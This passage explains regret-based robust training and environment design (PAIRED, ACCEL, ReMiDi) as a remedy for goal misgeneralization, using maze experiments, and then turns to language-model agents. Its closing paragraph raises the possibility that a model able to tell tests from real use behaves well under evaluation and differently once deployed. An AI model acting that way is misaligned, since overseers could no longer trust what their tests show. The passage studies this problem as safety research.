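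A mouse that loses 0.8 in revealing mazes fails this test for any ε below 0.8, even if only one maze in a million is revealing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of optimal under every distribution must pass the test.

This is a robust guarantee on regret instead of return, and it has similar limits. It covers only the mazes in the designers' set. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train in revealing mazes once they are found, and that the reward is correct there. Without revealing situations, no choice of objective helps. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

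### Regret-based environment design

To minimize the largest regret, a training method has to find the environments where regret is high. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a method called PAIRED, which uses three learners:

1. An adversary builds an environment, for example by placing the walls, the start and the goal of a maze.
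2. The agent in training and a second agent, the antagonist, each attempt it several times.
3. The method estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the first agent's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the first agent learns to lower it.

If faster solutions get more reward, the adversary gets the most reward by proposing the easiest task that the antagonist can solve and the agent can't. The tasks therefore get harder as the agent improves.

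The adversaries in most robust training lower the agent's return instead. The difference matters when some environments are hopeless, as in this made-up example:

| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Goal behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimizes return picks the third maze, where the agent can learn nothing. One that maximizes regret picks the second.

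The return-minimizing adversary has a flawed objective, which a better training algorithm would not fix. If returns are never negative and the set of mazes contains an unsolvable one, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, so a mouse that never moves is rated as robust as an expert. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with return-minimizing adversaries, under most training mixtures about 80% of the mazes the adversaries kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. The resulting agents did badly even when the cheese was in its usual corner.

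Dennis and colleagues give conditions under which minimizing regret avoids this. Suppose every success is worth between 8 and 10, every failure is worth between 0 and 1, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is never above 2, while failing at a solvable task gives a regret of at least 7. A policy that minimizes the largest regret therefore never fails at a solvable task. The argument holds whenever the gap between success and failure is wider than the range within either.

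In experiments, PAIRED agents solved a hand-built labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained against a return-minimizing adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained with domain randomization solved neither. In a simulated one-legged hopper task, the return-minimizing adversary drove the agent's reward to zero once the adversary reached full strength, and the agent then performed poorly when masses and forces changed. These results, all from simulation, are evidence that training against a worst-case adversary can leave an agent incapable.

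However, regret counts a missed gain as heavily as a loss of the same size, so it does not measure safety. This is why the two-path robot crossed the wet floor under minimax regret. The same weighting makes regret useful for correcting excessive caution, but designers who want an agent to avoid a serious harm still have to penalise that harm in the reward.

### What happened in the grid worlds

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return in each environment, which is rarely available. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two successors to PAIRED that estimate regret instead. Prioritized level replay (PLR) samples training mazes, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains on them again. ACCEL does the same but also makes small edits to the mazes, such as moving a wall. Both estimate regret as the highest return the agent has ever had in that maze minus its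 current average. The researchers also ran versions that calculated the best possible return exactly, to see what a better estimator would achieve.

The experiments used three tasks. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in the second, it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training mazes for this third task had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was useful, while the revealing mazes had 10 keys and only 3 chests.

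To train a mouse that generalized correctly, domain randomization needed about 10% of training mazes to be revealing in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. With 1% revealing mazes in the corner task, its mouse still pursued the wrong goal, while every regret-based method trained one that generalized correctly. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three tasks at every nonzero share of revealing mazes tested, down to 0.001%. In the dish task, when revealing mazes were very rare, domain randomization did worse after 1.5 billion training steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

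The weaker methods failed when revealing mazes became too rare. PLR can replay only mazes it has already drawn, and ACCEL's edits in the main experiments could not turn an ordinary maze into a revealing one. When its edits could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL worked even if the original training mazes included no revealing ones, because the edits created them.

In the key task, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. The estimate depends on the agent having done well in a maze at least once, perhaps by luck. With so few chests, this rarely happened, so the method underestimated how much reward the agent was missing. Some trained mice also had blind spots, particular positions where they failed to get the cheese.

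The results on the dish task depended heavily on how objects were encoded in the mouse's input. The researchers had encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When they encoded each only once, all the methods were fairly robust, including domain randomization.

Researchers are working on better estimates of regret, as in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026). Others have replaced regret with learnability. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), for example, favours levels that the agent solves some of the time. This may teach skills well, but it could fail to expose a wrong goal. A mouse that always ignores the cheese never solves a maze that would reveal its wrong goal, so that maze would have no learnability despite its high regret.

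### When different environments look the same

The proof that minimizing regret excludes the wrong goal assumed that the mouse could see the whole maze. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what can go wrong when the agent can't see everything. Some levels are T-shaped corridors with the goal at one end of the crossbar, and the agent can't see which end. It earns 1 for choosing the correct end and −1 for the wrong one. The best it can do is guess, which earns 0 on average and has a regret of 1. The other levels are ordinary mazes, where the agent earns 0.9 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.

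Regret in the ordinary mazes can never exceed 0.9, so a regret-maximizing adversary eventually chooses only T-shaped corridors, where the agent has nothing left to learn. An agent that fails every ordinary maze still meets the minimax-regret standard. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' regret bound for such problems includes an added term, the difference between the unavoidable regret in the worst levels and in the levels met after training. Here that difference is 1, which exceeds the maximum regret in an ordinary maze, so the bound places no limit on how badly the agent can do there.

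Beukman and colleagues propose solving the problem in stages. Their method, ReMiDi, first finds a minimax-regret policy. It then fixes the agent's behaviour for everything the agent might observe in the levels the adversary used, and minimizes the largest regret over the remaining levels. It repeats this until it has covered every level. The worst-case regret never rises, and the agent can learn the ordinary mazes. Covering every level is infeasible in large problems, so the process has to stop early.

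### How much designers have to foresee

The usual objection to worst-case training is that it protects only against variation somebody foresaw. This is partly unfair. A designer lists parameters, not individual cases, and a 13 × 13 grid in which each cell may or may not be a wall has about 7 × 10⁵⁰ layouts. Nobody told the PAIRED adversary what a maze was, yet it built structures that prepared the agent for mazes. An uncertainty set over transition probabilities can be broader still, because it limits the size of an effect without naming the cause. Oil, ice and a worn wheel all raise the chance of slipping, and a robot that has planned for a chance of 0.9 is ready for any of them. (KL sets are an exception for outcomes that the nominal model rules out.)

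Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that more capable AI should also make the adversary better at finding the rare situations that expose a wrong goal. The method might then improve as the danger grows.

But the adversary can vary only what the designers let it change. If it can move the walls but not the cheese, it will never expose a mouse that runs to the corner rather than to the cheese. A more serious difficulty, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge, is that reward functions may be wrong in exactly the rare cases their method depends on. An agent trained on average return might largely ignore a mistake in the reward that affects 1% of its training, but regret-based training can concentrate on that 1%, so the agent may learn the mistake thoroughly.

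Greater competence can also make an agent with the wrong goal more dangerous. A mouse that gets lost in unfamiliar mazes does less damage than one that reliably reaches the wrong place, and the same would be true of more powerful agents. It therefore matters whether robust training has corrected the agent's goal or only improved its skills.

Pessimism about novel situations offers some protection against both unknown environments and wrong rewards. Ebtekar and Cohen argue that an agent can't exploit reward errors in situations that it avoids and its mentors never enter. This protection requires safe mentors and an idealized prior, whereas regret-based training runs on ordinary hardware. On present evidence, worst-case training can make agents safer against changes that designers can simulate and score correctly, including many specific cases that nobody thought of, but the experiments give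 little reason to expect broader protection.

### Language-model agents

*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reviews evidence that language-model agents do substantially worse when users are vague or tools return incomplete, outdated or wrong results, and that one such error often spreads through the rest of the task. Researchers applied worst-case methods to language models several times in 2026, but usually took the worst case over something other than the agent's environment.

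*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) puts an uncertainty set around the training losses on segments of a response, which raised the score on the MATH-500 mathematics test by 4.4 percentage points. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) works with groups of prompts. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the hardest adversarial prompts within a ball around the training data. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) does concern agents, but it deals with disturbances to the model's own parameters or internal signals, such as noise or compression.

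The word "regret" can mislead, because *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses it to compare the worst loss over several sources of training data with the lowest achievable worst-case loss. None of these studies guarantees a language-model agent's return over a set of environments, or tests minimax regret as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

The closest link is in how developers build training tasks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) connects PAIRED to newer systems that write environments as code, including databases and tools. These systems could supply the variety that regret-based training needs, but someone would still have to score the results correctly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that human feedback may reward results that only look correct. It adds that scoring each intermediate step works for mathematics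 but has not been shown to detect an agent that pursues the wrong objective over a long task.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built language models that fail in this way. They first taught a small model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. Apart from the label, the questions are identical. Reinforcement learning on the A questions then selected for Alice's behaviour, so accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions and fell from 40% to zero on the B questions. An adversary that could attach either label would find this failure immediately.

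In another version, the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model on those tasks but not on tasks from 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve it on 2027 tasks. These models are artificial, and an adversary could write a false date on a prompt. But Barzdukas and colleagues point to extensive evidence that leading models can distinguish artificial tests from real use. A model that can tell the difference might behave well in every environment an adversary builds but differently once people rely on it.
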